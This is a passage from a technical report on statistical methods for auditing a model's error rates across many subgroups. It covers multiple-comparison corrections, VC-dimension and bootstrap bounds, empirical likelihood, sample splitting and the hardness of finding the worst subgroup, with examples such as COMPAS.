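Probability theorists call the inequality the union bound, and statisticians call the method the Bonferroni correction. The correction does not require subgroups to be independent, so they may share any number of cases. When subgroups overlap heavily, their bounds tend to fail together, which makes the correction stricter than necessary. Other methods use this dependence to give tighter bounds.

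In the running example of 200 subgroups with a true error rate of 10%, the typical worst subgroup has 10 errors in 40 cases, so its ordinary bound of 14.2% is false. Each ordinary bound has a 4.2% chance of failing, so on average 8 of the 200 fail. The correction limits each bound's failure probability to 0.05/200 = 0.00025, and BETA.INV(0.00025, 10, 31) gives this subgroup a bound of 6.7%, which is true. A corrected bound exceeds 10% only if its subgroup has at least 13 errors, and the chance of that happening anywhere in the audit is 1.8%.

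With the correction, the margin in Hoeffding's bound becomes √(ln(4,000)/80), or 32.2 percentage points. The lower bound is then 25% − 32.2% = −7.2%, which is valid but uninformative because an error rate can't be negative.

The auditor can get a higher bound than 6.7% without new data. The 200 subgroups make up the whole population, so the worst of them must have an error rate at least as high as the overall rate. If the auditor had put the whole population on the list as a 201st entry, with 800 errors in 8,000 cases, the corrected exact bound for that entry would have been 8.9%. A list of only small subgroups can miss evidence that the model does badly everywhere.

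The correction changes the European example more. Correcting for 2,592 subgroups lowers the exact bound for 3 errors in 3 cases from 37% to 2.7%, so an observed error rate of 100% is compatible with a true rate of 10%.

### What a longer list costs

In Hoeffding's formula, dividing δ by K changes ln(1/δ) to ln(K/δ), and Maurer and Pontil give the matching formula for empirical Bernstein. The margin therefore grows with the square root of the logarithm of K. At δ = 0.05, moving from one subgroup to 200 multiplies ln(K/δ) by 2.8, so each subgroup needs 2.8 times as many cases for the same margin. Moving from 200 to 2,000 requires 28% more cases per subgroup.

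The exact bound follows a similar pattern. For 10 errors in 40 at 95% confidence, it is

- 14.2% for one subgroup
- 10.0% for 10
- 6.7% for 200
- 5.1% for 2,000
- 3.9% for 20,000

The first few subgroups added to the list reduce the audit's power the most. Suppose the tolerance is 10% and a subgroup of 40 cases has a true error rate of 30%. If the auditor named only this subgroup in advance, 8 errors are enough for a flag, and the audit detects the subgroup 94% of the time. If it is one of 200 on the list, a flag requires 13 errors, and the audit detects it 42% of the time.

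Small refinements of the correction barely tighten the bounds. If the subgroups are independent, each bound can have a failure probability of 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/K), known as the Šidák correction. For 200 subgroups this is 0.000256 instead of 0.00025, which raises the lower bound in the running example from 6.74% to 6.76%. *SafeRestore* (2026), which certifies an image-restoration system on two error rates, recomputed its exact upper bounds under both corrections and under none. The Šidák correction made almost no difference, and dropping the correction lowered the largest bound only from 16.7% to 15.7%. The correction is small for two bounds, however, and dropping it would have a larger effect for an auditor with 200 subgroups.

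The union bound also lets an auditor combine bounds on different quantities. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) attacks a system that is supposed to protect private data. It computes an exact lower bound on how often the attack correctly detects a private record and an exact upper bound on how often it raises a false alarm, dividing the failure probability between them. The two bounds together give a lower bound on the privacy loss. A subgroup auditor could similarly get a lower bound on the gap between two groups' errors by subtracting an upper bound on one group's error from a lower bound on the other's.

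Software for subgroup audits often corrects its significance tests for multiple comparisons but not its confidence intervals. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) describes a medical imaging toolbox with Wilson intervals, a minimum group size and the Holm–Bonferroni correction for its significance tests. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with δ/K, the next with δ/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. It can flag more subgroups than plain Bonferroni, but only when Bonferroni flags at least one, because both compare the smallest p-value with δ/K. Holm's method therefore doesn't help an auditor who is looking for a single witness.

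### Dividing δ unequally

The union bound works for any division of δ among the subgroups. If the bound for each subgroup G has failure probability at most δ_G, and the δ_G add up to no more than δ, all the bounds are correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Statisticians call this weighted Bonferroni. Langford covers the Occam's razor bound, a version for bounding the errors of many candidate classifiers at once.

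An auditor who suspects certain subgroups beforehand can give them a larger share of δ. In the running example, suppose 10 of the 200 subgroups are suspected and together get half of δ. Each of them then has δ_G = 0.0025, and the other 190 have about 0.00013 each. For 10 errors in 40, the lower bound rises from 6.7% to 9.1% in a suspected subgroup and falls to 6.2% in any other. At a tolerance of 10%, a suspected subgroup is now flagged at 11 errors instead of 13, which raises the power against a true rate of 30% from 42% to 69%. The others are still flagged at 13, so their power is unchanged at this tolerance.

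Weights also suit lists that grow with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 20 subgroups with one condition (such as "women"), 180 with two and 960 with three. An equal division gives every subgroup δ/1,160. If each of the three levels gets a third of δ, a one-condition subgroup gets δ/60, about 19 times as much, while a three-condition subgroup gets δ/2,880, less than half its equal share. The bounds loosen only logarithmically as a subgroup's share shrinks, so those for the many small subgroups are only slightly looser than under an equal division.

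The auditor must choose the weights before seeing any errors, since otherwise they could give all of δ to whichever subgroup looked worst. If the subgroups don't overlap, the weights may depend on how many cases each one has. With δ_G = 0.00025, for instance, a subgroup of three cases cannot have a lower bound above 6.3%, so its share of δ would be more useful in a larger subgroup. When subgroups overlap, though, the counts can be informative about error rates. For example, knowing that most of the sampled women are over 80 changes how many errors to expect among the women. It is then safer to set the weights from population statistics or an earlier sample.

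A related method avoids dividing δ. The auditor fixes an order for the subgroups, tests each in turn against the tolerance with the full δ, and stops at the first one that isn't flagged. To make any false flag, the auditor must first wrongly flag the earliest subgroup whose error is within the tolerance, which has probability at most δ. Basu uses this approach to choose how confident a voice assistant must be before it reuses a stored response. With the error limit at 10%, the assistant could answer 94.0% of queries with stored responses on one benchmark, compared with 73.8% when Basu divided δ among all the candidate thresholds. Thresholds have a natural order because raising the threshold can only reduce the errors. Subgroups usually have no such order, and a single acceptable subgroup near the top of the list would end the audit before it reached the bad ones.

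## Bounds for overlapping or infinite families

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when subgroups overlap, sometimes much stricter. Suppose a model errs equally often at every age, and an auditor wants a 95% lower bound for every subgroup of the form "patients under age t". In a large sample, each Bonferroni bound is 3.9 standard errors below the observed error rate with 1,000 age limits, and 5.3 with a million. If the auditor allows every possible age limit, K is infinite, δ/K is zero and every lower bound falls to zero. Dividing δ unequally would not help, because nobody can list the values of a continuous quantity one by one.

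A margin of 2.65 standard errors is enough for all the age limits at once if each subgroup contains at least 5% of the population. A Bonferroni correction requires about the same margin for only 12 subgroups.

### VC dimension

An infinite family can be treated like a finite list when many of its subgroups contain the same sampled patients. Among 8,000 patients of different ages, varying a single age limit produces only 8,001 different sets of sampled patients. Age ranges with both a lower and an upper limit produce n(n + 1)/2 + 1 sets for n patients, or about 32 million here, which is still a tiny fraction of the 2^8,000 possible sets.

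The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how fast this number can grow. It is the size of the largest set of cases from which the family can pick out every possible subset.

- Intervals, such as age ranges, have a VC dimension of 2. Given two patients aged 40 and 60, an age range can include neither, either one or both. Given three patients, no range includes the youngest and the oldest but leaves out the one in between.
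- Half-spaces are subgroups whose members score above a cut-off on a weighted sum of attributes. With two attributes, the boundary is a straight line. A line can cut off any subset of three points that do not lie in a row, but no four points allow this, so the VC dimension is 3. With D attributes it is D + 1.

A family with VC dimension d picks out at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) different subsets of n cases, which grows like n^d instead of 2^n. A fixed list of K subgroups has VC dimension at most log₂ K.

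The VC dimension of a family of subgroups determines whether an auditor can trust all of the family's estimates at once. This trust requires uniform convergence, which *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes as the gaps between observed and true values all becoming small simultaneously. According to a theorem in *Indexability, concentration, and VC theory* (2010), the observed shares of all the sets in a family converge uniformly to their true shares, whatever the population, if and only if the family's VC dimension is finite. The family of all possible subgroups has infinite VC dimension, so no useful bound covers it.

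### A finite-sample bound

The theorem concerns shares of the whole population, but an error rate is a ratio of two shares: the share of cases that belong to G and are errors, divided by the share that belong to G. When G is small, a small mistake in either share can change the ratio a lot. Balsubramani, Dasgupta and colleagues (2019), in *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification*, prove a bound for such ratios. Applied to an audit, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that every subgroup in a family of VC dimension d satisfies

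|observed error rate − e(G)| ≤ √(1000 × (d ln(8n) + ln(4/δ)) / n_G)

Subtracting the right-hand side from the observed rate gives L(G). A subgroup of mass m has about mn members in the sample, so the margin shrinks roughly as 1/√(mn). Quadrupling the sample nearly halves the margin, and a subgroup with a quarter of the mass has twice the margin. An older argument bounds the two shares separately and then divides them, which makes the margin proportional to 1/m. If the subgroups are intervals and the sample has 10,000 cases, then ignoring constants, the older argument gives useful bounds only for subgroups above 1.4% of the population, and the newer one for subgroups above 0.18%.

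However, the constants matter in practice. With a sample of 8,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the bound for intervals is never informative, because an interval would have to contain more than 26,000 cases. In a sample of a million, even a subgroup with 100,000 members has a margin of 60 percentage points.

Much of this slack comes from simplifying the formula. An intermediate inequality in the proof gives a tighter but still weak bound. It uses the number of sets that the family can pick out from 2n cases, because the usual proof compares the sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. In a sample of 8,000 cases, an interval with 800 errors in 4,000 cases gets a lower bound of 9.1%. If the auditor had fixed a list of 1,275 intervals in advance, the exact bound with Bonferroni would be 17.6%. An interval needs at least 249 errors to get a lower bound above zero from the inequality, so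 the subgroup with 10 errors in 40 cases does not get one.

The factor ln(8n) cannot simply be dropped, because Balsubramani and colleagues show that no bound can depend on d, δ and n_G alone. Subgroups that do not overlap have a VC dimension of 1, however many there are. Suppose there are n equally common types of case, each its own subgroup, and the model errs on half the cases of every type. In a sample of n cases, there is a substantial chance that some type appears about ln n / ln ln n times and that the model errs every time. The observed error rate for that type is then 100% and the true rate is 50%, but a bound that ignored n would require the gap to shrink towards zero as n grows. A low VC dimension therefore does not remove the winner's curse.

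### Bootstrapping the largest deviation

The procedure of Cherian and Candès estimates the necessary margin from the data instead of deriving it for the worst imaginable population. Bootstrapping means drawing new samples from the sample itself to see how much the results vary. For error rates, the basic version works like this:

1. Compute the observed error rate ê(G) and the sample share r(G) = n_G/n of every subgroup.
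2. Draw n cases from the audit sample at random with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all.
3. Recompute every subgroup's share, r*(G), and error rate, e*(G), in this resample.
4. Record the largest value of r(G) × r*(G) × (e*(G) − ê(G)) over the whole family.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (Cherian and Candès used 500 resamples), and let t be the 1 − δ quantile of the recorded values.
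6. Set L(G) = ê(G) − t/r(G)².

To bound the gap between a subgroup's error and an average, the auditor also recomputes the average in step 3, so the bound accounts for the uncertainty in both.

The resamples differ from the sample roughly as the sample differs from the population. If the highest resampled rates tend to exceed the observed ones by some amount, the observed rates probably exceed the true ones by a similar amount. Resampling accounts for overlap because every subgroup's deviation comes from the same resample. The error rates for patients under 60 and patients under 61 deviate together, so adding the second subgroup hardly changes the largest deviation.

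Step 4 uses two shares because simply recording the largest e*(G) − ê(G) fails in small subgroups. A subgroup with one sampled case has an observed error rate of 0% or 100%, and that rate is the same in every resample that includes the case, even though the true rate could be almost anything. Using the largest difference would also subtract the same margin from every subgroup. If subgroups of 40 can easily overshoot by 15 points, the whole population would get a 15-point margin too.

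Multiplying by the two shares fixes the first problem, since a subgroup with 1% of the sample now contributes only about a ten-thousandth of its deviation. But step 6 has to undo the multiplication, which makes that subgroup's margin 10,000 times as wide as the whole population's, when ordinary sampling error would justify only 10 times. In the interval example, Cherian and Candès found these bounds useless for all but the longest intervals.

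Their second repair divides each deviation by a scale factor before taking the largest. With the setting they recommend, the bound becomes

L(G) = ê(G) − t × σ × max(r(G), m)^(3/2) / r(G)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the score in the whole sample and t comes from the rescaled deviations. For subgroups with a share of at least m, the margin simplifies to tσ/√r(G), which grows with falling size at the ordinary rate. Below m it grows much faster: a subgroup with half that share has four times the margin, where sampling error alone would give 1.4 times. The minimum mass is therefore a soft limit, since smaller subgroups still get valid bounds but wide ones. Cherian and Candès set m to 1%. The unscaled version remains tighter for the very largest subgroups.

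The auditor can also replace σ with a separate estimate for each subgroup, which would narrow the margins for subgroups whose errors vary less. Cherian and Candès advise against this unless it is critical, because the extra estimates can make the bounds less reliable in small samples. With a common σ, the bounds remain valid even when some subgroups are noisier than others, because the noisy subgroups produce large deviations, which raise t for every subgroup.

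The guarantee is asymptotic. If the score is bounded and the family has finite VC dimension, the probability that all the bounds are correct converges to 1 − δ as the sample grows, but the theorem gives no guarantee for any particular sample size. The VC bound holds at every sample size, but as a result it is far too conservative for most populations.

The theorem covers infinite families, but each resample requires finding the largest deviation, which is computationally hard for most infinite families. In practice, auditors have to use a large finite family instead, for example by allowing only certain endpoints for intervals. With 1,275 intervals and 1,600 cases, an audit took under 7 seconds on a 2020 laptop.

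### How well the bootstrap works

Cherian and Candès tested their bounds on simulated data for which they could compute the true error. In one experiment, a linear model predicted an outcome that became noisier as the input x increased. The score was the squared prediction error, and the subgroups were intervals of x. The bounds had a nominal confidence of 90%. Power was the share of intervals with a true mean squared error below 0.5 that the audit certified as below 0.5.

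| Cases | All bounds correct (rescaled) | Power (rescaled) | Power (unscaled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84.0% | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 81.0% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 84.5% | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 800 | 88.5% | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 1,600 | 88.0% | 0.74 | 0.38 |

Each row uses 200 trials, so the coverage figures have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The results for 800 and 1,600 cases are consistent with the nominal 90%. The 81% at 200 cases is too low to be chance. At that size, the audit issued at least one false bound in 19% of trials, almost twice the nominal 10%.

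These are upper bounds on error, so the power figures measure how often an auditor could certify a good subgroup, not how often a lower bound would detect a bad one. Lower bounds on rare errors may well be safer in small samples, because the observed error rate is then skewed in a direction that tends to lower the bounds, but the experiments did not test this.

The experiments on prediction sets also used certifying bounds. In the first section's audit of 1,275 intervals, the lower bound on coverage was 80.2% for intervals of length 1 and 83.0% for those of length 2. Such bounds can be loose. In a smaller audit, with 400 cases and 90% confidence, the lower bounds were 81.1% and 80.1% for two intervals whose true coverage was 92.4% and 89.5%. Even with 1,600 cases, the bounds certified only 5.5% of the intervals that met the 90% target, because many of those intervals had coverage only just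 above 90%.

Cherian and Candès also describe a version that gives each subgroup a yes or no at a preset tolerance instead of a bound. It should issue a false certificate in at most 10% of audits. In the hardest case, where every interval's true error lay exactly at the tolerance, it issued one in 17% of audits with 400 cases and 9.5% of those with 1,600. In the experiment with growing noise, its power at 1,600 cases was 0.71, slightly below the 0.74 of the rescaled bounds.

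### The COMPAS audit

COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, became controversial because its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants than for white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the fair comparison was positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. Cherian and Candès tested this reply on 2,525 Black and white defendants with high-risk labels. With 90% confidence, the positive predictive value was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants, so a high-risk label was no less accurate for them. Cherian and Candès note that this comparison did not need their new method because it involves a single subgroup named in advance.

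They then computed simultaneous 90% intervals for 58 subgroups defined by race, sex and age, again using white defendants as the reference. Several subgroups of Black defendants had intervals consistent with the same predictive value as the reference, while younger men tended to have higher values.

The audit of false positive rates flagged nearly every subgroup under 25. The size of this family is uncertain because the journal version gives the number of subgroups as 48 in the text and 58 in a figure caption. The flags also showed that the excess false positives among Black defendants were concentrated in the young. When Cherian and Candès searched for predictive values more than 5 points below the average, they flagged only women, women under 25 and white women under 25. The two measures can flag different people because the false positive rate depends on mistakes among those who did not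 reoffend, while the predictive value depends on mistakes among those labelled high-risk.

### Controlling the share of false flags

The COMPAS flags come from the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. For each subgroup, the auditor computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one if the subgroup's true error equaled the tolerance. The procedure sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which the p-value is at most kδ/K, and flags the first k subgroups.

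With 200 subgroups and δ = 0.1, a subgroup flagged alone must have a p-value of at most 0.0005, as under Bonferroni. If 20 subgroups are flagged, the largest of their p-values can be as high as 0.01. The threshold rises as more subgroups qualify because one false flag matters less among twenty than on its own.

Simultaneous validity keeps the probability of even one false finding below δ. An auditor needs it for certificates, for lower bounds that people will quote as numbers, and for any finding that must stand alone, such as a claim in court that a model fails older women. Controlling the false discovery rate suits an auditor who is listing subgroups to investigate further and can tolerate a few wasted follow-ups. The false discovery rate guarantee covers the list as a whole, not any single entry taken from it.

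A list of flags can still show that some subgroup's error exceeds the tolerance, even if the auditor can't tell which flags are true. If no subgroup exceeded the tolerance, every flag would be false, and the share of false flags would be 100% in any audit that issued flags. To keep the expected share to 10%, the audit could then issue flags at most 10% of the time. So if it does issue flags, the auditor can say with 90% confidence that the worst-case subgroup error is above the tolerance.

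Overlap makes the share of false flags harder to interpret. The three subgroups with low predictive value on COMPAS are nested, so a single problem among young white women could account for all of them. Suppose an audit issues 18 correct flags for overlapping versions of one subgroup and 2 false flags for two unrelated subgroups. The share of false flags is then 10%, even though two of the three distinct findings are false.

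Cherian and Candès prove that their procedure controls the false discovery rate in large samples if the comparison value is known and either the subgroups are disjoint or the score is 0 or 1. Counting errors uses a 0-or-1 score, so the subgroups may overlap in that case. On income predictions for California, with 89 subgroups and a tolerance of 50% errors, the average share of flags that were false was 4.5% with 100 cases and 1.4% with 3,200, well below the permitted 10%. The experiment measured only false flags, so it does not show how many bad subgroups the audit missed.

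The proof also assumes that no subgroup is vanishingly small and that the score varies within each one. These assumptions matter because the p-values depend on a bootstrap standard error. For a subgroup with 3 errors in 3 cases, that standard error is zero, as it is in the Wald interval, and so the p-value is zero too. An auditor who uses this method for error rates should set a minimum subgroup size or compute the p-values from the binomial distribution.

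### Empirical likelihood

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, reweight the sampled cases instead of resampling them. To test whether e(G) could be 15%, they choose the weights with the largest product among those that add up to 1 and make the weighted error rate in G exactly 15%. Without the error-rate constraint, equal weights of 1/n give the largest product. The more the constraint lowers the product, the less plausible the candidate rate. Minus twice the logarithm of the ratio of the constrained product to the unconstrained one approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, so the auditor can look up the threshold in a table. For a 95% lower bound, L(G) is the lowest rate for which this statistic is at most 2.71.

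When the score is 0 or 1, the empirical likelihood statistic reduces to 2n_G × KL(q‖p), where q is the observed error rate, p is the candidate rate and KL is the distance measure used to derive Hoeffding's bound. For 10 errors in 40 cases, empirical likelihood gives a lower bound of 15.0%, slightly above the exact 14.2%. For 3 errors in 3 cases, it gives 100%, because reweighting three errors cannot lower the rate. An auditor who counts errors is better off with the exact bound. Empirical likelihood is more useful for scores such as squared errors, which the exact bound cannot handle, and it requires no separate estimate of their variance.

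However, it doesn't solve the problem of large or overlapping families. The joint version tests K subgroups together against a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom. This gives a region for all K disparities at once, but the individual bounds read from it are wide. With 10 separate subgroups, each bound lies about 4.3 standard errors from the observed value, compared with 2.6 under Bonferroni. The theory also excludes lists with redundant subgroups. For example, when the auditor tests for zero disparity, the list can't contain men, women and everyone, because zero disparity for men and for women implies zero disparity for everyone.

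Tang and colleagues compared their method with the unscaled bootstrap on simulated data with 2 to 10 disjoint subgroups and 2,000 to 8,000 cases. Their nominal 95% regions contained the truth in 93.7% to 95.5% of trials, compared with 89.4% to 93.3% for the bootstrap's. The bootstrap's coverage did not move towards 95% as the sample grew, although it should according to the theorem of Cherian and Candès, so the gap may be partly due to how the comparison was set up.

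With 4,000 cases and 10 subgroups, the simulations took 50 minutes for the bootstrap and 28 for empirical likelihood. With 400 cases, empirical likelihood was slower. A much faster variant measures the squared distance of the weights from 1/n and has a closed-form solution. It finished the 4,000-case simulations in about 2 seconds, but its coverage was only 91% with 10 subgroups and 2,000 cases.

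A more serious difficulty arises when the auditor compares a subgroup with an average estimated from the same sample. Tang and colleagues state that the chi-squared distribution still applies when the estimated average replaces the true one. However, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026), a follow-up by three of the four authors, requires the error in that average to be much smaller than ordinary sampling error. An average from the same audit sample will generally not meet this requirement.

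On COMPAS, Tang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points for the gap in positive predictive value between Black and white defendants, based on 2,174 cases. That margin of 2 points is about right for a single rate measured on that many people. But if the two rates are around 60%, comparing two groups with that combined size gives a margin of at least 4 points, which is as large as the estimated gap. The bootstrap avoids this mistake by recomputing the average in every resample. An auditor can also avoid it by bounding the error rate itself, which doesn't require estimating anything for comparison.

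### Certificates from failed tests

The certification algorithm of Tang and colleagues tests the hypothesis that all disparities are zero. If the test rejects it, the algorithm reports that the model is unfair, and otherwise it reports "Model fairness certified". But a failure to reject may only mean that the sample is too small. Suppose the target error rate is 10% and the model makes 3 errors on a subgroup's 10 cases. The statistic is 3.07, below the two-sided threshold of 3.84, so the algorithm would certify the subgroup even though its observed error rate is three times the target and the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 61%. With 30 errors in 100 cases, the statistic would be 30.7 and the algorithm would report that the model is unfair. Developers therefore have the same incentive to test fewer cases as under the optimist's test. If the certificate is based on an upper bound instead,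 more data makes a good model easier to certify.

The follow-up paper largely corrects this. Tang and colleagues start from a tolerance greater than zero and compute a one-sided lower bound on the disparity. They certify a violation (a flag, in this report's terms) if the bound exceeds the tolerance, and otherwise conclude only that the evidence is insufficient. They combine these tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but their proof that this controls false flags covers only disjoint subgroups.

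The same paper offers two more sensitive tests for early warnings, with the caution that an alert from them is not a formal finding. Both tests split a subgroup's cases into halves, then combine a comparison of the subgroup with the tolerance and a comparison of the halves with each other. The second comparison carries no information about the disparity, so about 5% of subgroups trigger an alert however well the model treats them. At the settings in the paper's simulations, the stronger test raises an alert 12.6% of the time when the disparity is exactly at the tolerance. For a violation that the ordinary 5% test detects half the time, the paper's large-sample formulas give this test a 62% chance of detection. The ordinary test has a 69% chance if the auditor allows it the same 12.6% rate of false alarms, and in large samples it almost never flags a subgroup that is well within the tolerance.

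## Searching for the worst subgroup and testing what is found

The bounds so far require the auditor to fix a family of subgroups before seeing any errors, and the bounds get looser as the family grows. The auditor can instead use part of the data to choose a subgroup and the rest to measure its error. This gives a single lower bound, which needs no correction for the number of subgroups searched.

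### An audit in two stages

1. Divide the audit sample at random into a search part and a test part.
2. In the search part, learn a rule that picks out cases on which the model often errs.
3. Freeze the rule in a form that a computer can apply to any new case.
4. Apply the rule to the test part, count the subgroup's members and errors there, and compute the ordinary exact bound with the full δ.

One way to learn the rule is to fit a regression tree to a variable that is 1 where the model erred and 0 elsewhere. The tree splits the cases on the attribute that best separates high error from low, then splits the resulting groups again. Each final group has a readable definition, such as "women over 70 with a side-view X-ray". Another way is to train a classifier to predict the model's errors and select every case whose predicted chance of an error exceeds a cut-off. For images, auditors often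 cluster the embeddings (the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent each image) and choose the cluster with the highest error rate.

The proof that the bound is valid is short. Let S be the search part and Ĝ the subgroup that the auditor learned from it. Once S is known, Ĝ is as fixed as a subgroup named in advance. The test cases are independent of S, so those that belong to Ĝ are random members of it, and the exact bound fails with probability at most δ:

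P(L(Ĝ) > e(Ĝ) | S) ≤ δ, for every possible S

Averaging over all the search parts that the auditor might have drawn gives

P(L(Ĝ) > e(Ĝ)) ≤ δ

The argument holds however many subgroups the search considered, whether the auditor compared a million rules or followed a hunch. If Ĝ belongs to a family of interest, L(Ĝ) is also a lower bound on that family's worst-case error, and Ĝ is a witness subgroup.

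The two parts must be independent, so all the X-rays of one patient have to go into the same part. The auditor must not adjust the rule after counting errors in the test part, or try several random splits and report the best result (repeated use of held-out data requires other methods). An auditor who tests several subgroups has to correct only for those. With 15 learned subgroups, each bound uses δ/15, even if the search rejected thousands of others.

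The rule should also not depend on whether the model was right. A rule that uses both the model's prediction and the correct label can select exactly the examples the model got wrong, and the resulting bound would be valid but useless.

### When splitting pays

Suppose an auditor searches a list of 200 subgroups in one half of the sample and tests the selected subgroup in the other half, where it has 12 errors in 30 cases. The 95% lower bound on its error rate is BETA.INV(0.05, 12, 19), or 25.0%. If the same subgroup has 24 errors in 60 cases in the full sample, an auditor who used the full sample and corrected for all 200 subgroups would get a lower bound of BETA.INV(0.00025, 24, 37), or 19.8%. Splitting gives the higher bound in this example, even though it uses half as many cases.

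With these counts, using the full sample gives a higher bound for lists of up to six subgroups, and splitting gives a higher bound for seven or more. The break-even point is similar in large samples. Halving the sample multiplies the margin by √2, from 1.645 standard errors to 2.33, which is also the Bonferroni margin for five subgroups on the full sample. If the list is long, the test part can be smaller than half. For 200 subgroups, testing on 22% of the data gives the same margin as the Bonferroni correction on the full sample, which leaves 78% for the search. The gain from splitting is small when subgroups overlap heavily. For the age limits in the previous section, a margin of 2.65 standard errors on the full sample covered the whole family.

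These comparisons make splitting look better than it is, because they assume that the subgroup's observed error rate is the same in both halves. It is usually higher in the search half because of the winner's curse. If 15 of the 24 errors were in the search half and 9 in the test half, the split bound would be 16.6%, which is below the corrected bound of 19.8%.

A search on half the data is also more likely to choose the wrong subgroup. Take the earlier example of 200 subgroups with 40 cases each, and suppose one has a true error rate of 30% and the others 10%. At a tolerance of 10%, the Bonferroni correction on the full sample detects the bad subgroup 42% of the time. If the auditor instead splits each subgroup's cases evenly and tests only the subgroup with the most errors in the search half, breaking ties at random, the search finds the bad subgroup about 41% of the time. When it does,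 the test flags the subgroup 76% of the time, so the whole procedure detects it only 31% of the time.

Splitting therefore wastes data when the list is short, or when the subgroups are so small that the search can't distinguish truly high error from chance. It works best for very large families of subgroups with plenty of cases in each. It also suits learned subgroups such as clusters, because there is no list to correct for.

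### Why finding the worst subgroup is hard

The number of subgroups is a bigger problem for computation than for statistics. Kearns and colleagues note that with d yes-or-no attributes, an auditor can estimate the rates of 2^d subgroups to within ε from a number of cases proportional to d/ε². But the auditor still has to find the worst subgroup. If a subgroup's definition can require, exclude or ignore each of 18 attributes, there are 387 million definitions, and a computer can check them all. With 50 attributes there are about 7 × 10²³, which is far too many to check.

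Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst subgroup, even without checking every one, is as hard as agnostic learning, the task of finding the rule in a family that best fits arbitrarily noisy labels. As before, they score a subgroup by its mass times its disparity, in either positive decisions or false positives.

The connection is easiest to see when half of all decisions are positive. Let a subgroup have mass a and a positive rate of 1/2 + b, and use its rule to predict the model's decisions, guessing "positive" for members and "negative" for everyone else. The guess is right for positive decisions inside the subgroup and negative ones outside it, which together have probability

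a(1/2 + b) + [1/2 − a(1/2 − b)] = 1/2 + 2ab

The subgroup with the largest product ab is therefore the rule that best predicts the decisions. Finding that rule is agnostic learning, which is believed to be intractable even for simple families. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no algorithm can always find a bad subgroup in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of attributes). This holds for half-spaces and for conjunctions, such as "Black and female and under 25".

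The theorem concerns the populations that are hardest to audit, and real ones may be easier. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) therefore studies an easier population, in which the attributes follow independent bell curves. It audits rates of positive decisions in homogeneous half-spaces, which are subgroups whose boundary passes through the centre of the population. For any fixed accuracy, its algorithm comes that close to the worst such subgroup in polynomial time. But each of these subgroups contains exactly half the population, so none of them is a small minority.

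Hsu and colleagues prove a negative result for general half-spaces, whose boundary can lie anywhere. The result assumes that learning with errors, a problem on which some modern cryptography relies, is hard. If a model's decisions alternate between positive and negative in thin parallel stripes across the population, two half-spaces can face each other and overlap only within one positive stripe. Together they include everyone, with the people in the overlap counted twice. Because of the extra positive decisions in the overlap, at least one of the half-spaces must have a positive rate that differs from the average.

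To an auditor who doesn't know the direction of the stripes, the decisions look like coin tosses. Distinguishing them from real coin tosses, for which every half-space has the same rate, would mean solving learning with errors. So if learning with errors is hard, as assumed, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell whether an unfair half-space exists, let alone find it.

These results limit the search but do not affect the validity of the bound. If a heuristic search finds a subgroup with a true error of 25% when the worst has 40%, the lower bound will probably be lower than it could have been, but the proof for split samples still applies because it does not require the search to find the worst subgroup. The bound is valid only if it is computed on fresh data, since even a poor search can find a subgroup that looks bad by chance in the data it searched.

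Failing to find a harmed subgroup is much weaker evidence than finding one. Hsu and colleagues warn against treating an optimisation program's failure to find one as proof of fairness, because commercial programs gain some of their speed by giving up the guarantee that they will find a harmed subgroup if it exists.

### How well search tools work

Early search tools often tested subgroups on the same data they had searched. One was Slice Finder, described in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018). It looks for large subgroups that a few attribute values can describe. For each candidate, it uses a t-test to compare the model's average loss (such as log-loss) inside and outside the subgroup. It also requires a minimum effect size, which is the difference in loss relative to how much the loss varies between cases. In one example, a model that predicts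 whether people earn more than $50,000 had a loss of 0.35 overall but 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with doctorates.

To correct for multiple testing, Slice Finder uses α-investing, in which each test uses up part of an error budget and each discovery restores some of it. This limits the expected number of false discoveries relative to the expected number of all discoveries.

α-investing corrects for the number of tests, but it requires valid p-values. Slice Finder can also find candidate subgroups by fitting a decision tree to the model's errors. A p-value computed from the cases used to fit the tree is too small, because the subgroup was selected for having many errors in those cases. Like other methods that control false discoveries, α-investing gives no lower bound for any particular subgroup.

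In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) searched for subgroups and tested them on separate data, dividing each dataset into four equal parts for training, searching, significance testing and final evaluation. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. They searched combinations of up to four conditions with at least 20 members and kept up to 100 subgroups with poor performance. For each subgroup, they drew 1,000 random sets of the same size and class balance from the significance-testing part and counted how many had an AUC at least as low as the subgroup's. They then corrected for multiple testing.

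| Dataset | Cases in total | Subgroups found | Subgroups that passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 199,523 | 100 | 99 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 100 | 77 |
| Bank | 45,211 | 100 | 22 |
| Approval | 690 | 41 | 0 |

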